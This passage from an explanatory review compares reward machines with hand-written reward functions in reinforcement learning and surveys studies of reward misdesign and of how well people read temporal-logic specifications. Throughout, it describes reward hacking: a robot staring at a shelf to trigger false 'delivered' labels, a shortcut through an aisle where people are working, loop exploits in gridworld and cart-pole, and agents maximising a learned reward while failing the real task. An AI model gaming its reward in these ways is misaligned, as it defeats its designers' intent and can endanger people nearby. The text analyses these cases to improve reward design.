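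There is also a form of bonus that is safe by construction. It gives each machine state a number $\Phi(y)$ for progress and changes the rewards to

$$\varrho'(y,\ell,y') = \varrho(y,\ell,y') + \gamma\,\Phi(y') - \Phi(y)$$

If $\Phi$ is 0.2 in *loaded* and 0 elsewhere, picking up an item adds 0.18 to the reward, each further step with it subtracts 0.02, and dropping it subtracts 0.2. Picking up an item and dropping it on the next step adds a discounted total of $0.18 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0$. The added terms cancel in the same way over any complete run that starts in *empty*, so the best policy stays the same. This method also works for a hand-written formula if the state includes the robot's load. Knox and colleagues found that designers rarely take this care. Of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 clearly used rewards for progress or good habits. Knox and colleagues examined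 eight of those 13 in detail, and none discussed whether the extra rewards changed the best policy.

### Loopholes that a machine leaves open

A machine responds only to labels, so events that no proposition names do not affect it. Suppose a shortcut through an aisle where people are working saves the robot three steps. The shortcut makes its delivery worth 37% more, and if there is no proposition for people, the machine does not penalize the shortcut. A hand-written formula has the same gap if its author forgets about people, but the machine's designer has to account for them in both the labelling function and the edges.

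The agent can also earn rewards for labels that are false. Suppose that the robot is loaded, and the delivery point is twelve steps away. When the robot faces a certain shiny shelf, its classifier wrongly reports "at the delivery point" 5% of the time, independently at each step. Waiting at the shelf for a false report is worth

$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.345$$

while a real delivery is worth $0.9^{11} \approx 0.314$. The robot does better by staring at the shelf. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk in their work on learned labels. A hand-written formula that used the same classifier would be just as vulnerable.

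Probabilistic machines can go wrong in one more way. Suppose that there are two pickup points. At the far one, which adds two steps, an item is always ready. At the near one, the designer believes that an item is ready 80% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. If the robot waits until it has an item, the values relative to an immediate pickup at the near point are:

| Pickup point | According to the machine | In reality |
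|---|---|---|
| Near | $0.8/(1 - 0.2 \times 0.9) \approx 0.976$ | $0.2/(1 - 0.8 \times 0.9) \approx 0.714$ |
| Far | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | $0.81$ |

The robot learns to use the near point and loses about 12% of the value it could have had. If it trains in a simulator where the machine makes the draws, more training will not reveal the mistake, because all of the robot's experience follows the wrong probability. A formula that checks whether a real robot is holding an item does not include this probability, and the robot can learn the true rate from experience. A deterministic machine with a proposition for "holding an item" has the same advantage.

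Even with a correct rate, the agent can learn the wrong behavior if the real outcomes are not independent from step to step. If "not ready" means that the item is out of stock for the day, a robot trained with a machine that makes a fresh draw at every step learns to wait beside the empty shelf.

### How often experts choose the wrong rewards

Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions by comparing outcomes whose ranking should be obvious. They could calculate the total rewards needed for the comparison in nine driving papers. In seven of those papers, a drive that crashed halfway to its destination received a higher total reward than leaving the car parked.

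Their second test measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward of an outcome. The test finds the probability of success $p$ at which attempting a task is exactly as good as doing nothing:

$$G(\text{nothing}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{accident})$$

None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest one would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for such drivers. (One of the papers was about a racing game, where this matters less.)

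The coffee machine with decorations also fails this test. Standing still earns 0, a delivery earns 1 and breaking a decoration earns 0, so $p = 0$, and any chance of a delivery justifies any risk to the decorations. The agent will also take large risks to save time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it prefers a risky route that delivers on the fourth step to a safe one that delivers on the tenth if the risk of breaking a decoration is below about 47%. The machine's separate state for a broken decoration only stops further rewards, although it makes the problem look solved. A designer who would rather go without coffee than accept more than a 1% risk needs a penalty of 99 on the edge into that state, ignoring discounting.

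In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, as they designed rewards for a small gridworld. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, food and water are in different corners, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

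One correct reward function gave 1 for "not hungry" and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added other rewards. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy.

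Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of rating how good each situation is without considering how the rewards add up over time. In their interviews, 83% of participants reasoned this way. A reward machine does not prevent this, because its designer also has to choose reward values. The cart-pole agents that stayed on the left to collect a reward of 2 per step exploited the same kind of error in a reward machine.

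Trial and error can hide such mistakes. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This can produce rewards that suit only one algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents performed with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. In the study with participants, 15 of the 22 people examined for this problem had already tried a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, worked much better than their final choice.

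People who write reward machines also tune the rewards in them. In a highway driving task, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained agents with several values for the rewards and penalties on the machine's edges and compared the resulting behaviour. Booth and colleagues tested only the four-number format, so their study shows how often people get rewards wrong but not whether a reward machine would have helped.

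### Reading and changing a specification

Supporters of formal specifications often argue that people can read and check them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Each person saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a rule in signal temporal logic. For each map, they had to decide whether all plans that followed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow it.

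Participants scored 45% on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers. They did no better with an indented English version or a decision tree than with the formula itself. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

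This bias is a particular problem for task specifications, because a loophole is a behaviour that satisfies the rule without achieving what the designer wanted. Siu and colleagues also found that, of 25 papers describing temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, none had tested this on anyone other than the authors.

Writing formulas seems to be harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave short linear temporal logic exercises to two groups of students taking a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

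| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Readers often wrongly thought that $\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta$ allows $\beta$ never to happen. Half of the first group of students and 9 of the 11 in the second made this error. Someone who read the formula for the coffee task this way would think that an agent could satisfy it by standing still. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a $\mathsf{G}$, which made a requirement meant for every step apply to only one.

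Neither study tested reward machines. A machine may be easier to read, because each edge describes one situation and one result. But finding a loophole still requires thinking about whole runs, which Siu and colleagues' participants found difficult. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example plans alongside a specification, and a machine makes this easy. The optimistic values that Corazza and colleagues calculate for each machine state also identify the highest-reward sequence of labels, so a designer can check whether that sequence is what they wanted. In the repeated pickup-and-drop example, the sequence would reveal the loophole.

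Neither format is always easier to change. A designer can move the coffee machine without editing the reward machine. But when the agent may do several errands in any order, a hand-written reward function with memory is more compact. It needs one bit of memory per errand, while each errand doubles the number of states in the reward machine, although a program could generate the reward machine.

### What the learning experiments compare

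Most published speed gains for reward machines, including those of CRM and UCBVI-PRM, come from comparing two algorithms that use the same machine, so they don't show whether a designer should write a machine instead of a reward formula.

Krug and Neider also tested agents without a machine. In one of their tasks, the agent visits two offices in order and then returns to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Q-learning given only the agent's position did poorly, as expected. A DQN given the last 100 states also did worse than agents with the machine, although 100 states should have been enough to cover the task. A compact memory is therefore much easier to learn from than a long history. But a variable that counted the completed stages would have supplied the same memory, and they did not test one.

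The key-and-door experiment of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues did compare a machine with a hand-written reward. The environment's own reward is $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{\max}$ for opening the door after $n$ steps, and 0 for running out of time. Across all seven grid sizes, the reported averages and spreads are consistent with success in all 35 runs with the machine and in 21 of 35 without it:

| Grid size | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
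|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes without the machine, out of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The agents without the machine did as badly on the smallest grid as on the largest, so chance probably plays a large part in these figures. The agents with the machine got an extra reward for picking up the key and could see the machine's state, but a hand-written formula could have provided both.

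Li and colleagues, whose reward machines run on learned propositions, come closer to comparing formats, but their alternative was a learned reward function, not a hand-written one. They trained a neural network on the same labelled recordings to predict the rewards for each whole task directly, with the seven tasks specified in advance. Agents trained on the network's rewards averaged 0 on six tasks and −0.14 on the seventh. In the gridworld, the network gave almost no reward for most behaviour, probably because the recordings contained few successes. With the robot arm, agents earned high rewards from the network but achieved almost nothing on the real task.

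The machine did better because its classifier only had to recognise simple facts, which the machine combined. This is good evidence for building rewards from simple propositions. A short hand-written program that used the same classifier and kept track of completed steps would probably have done as well.
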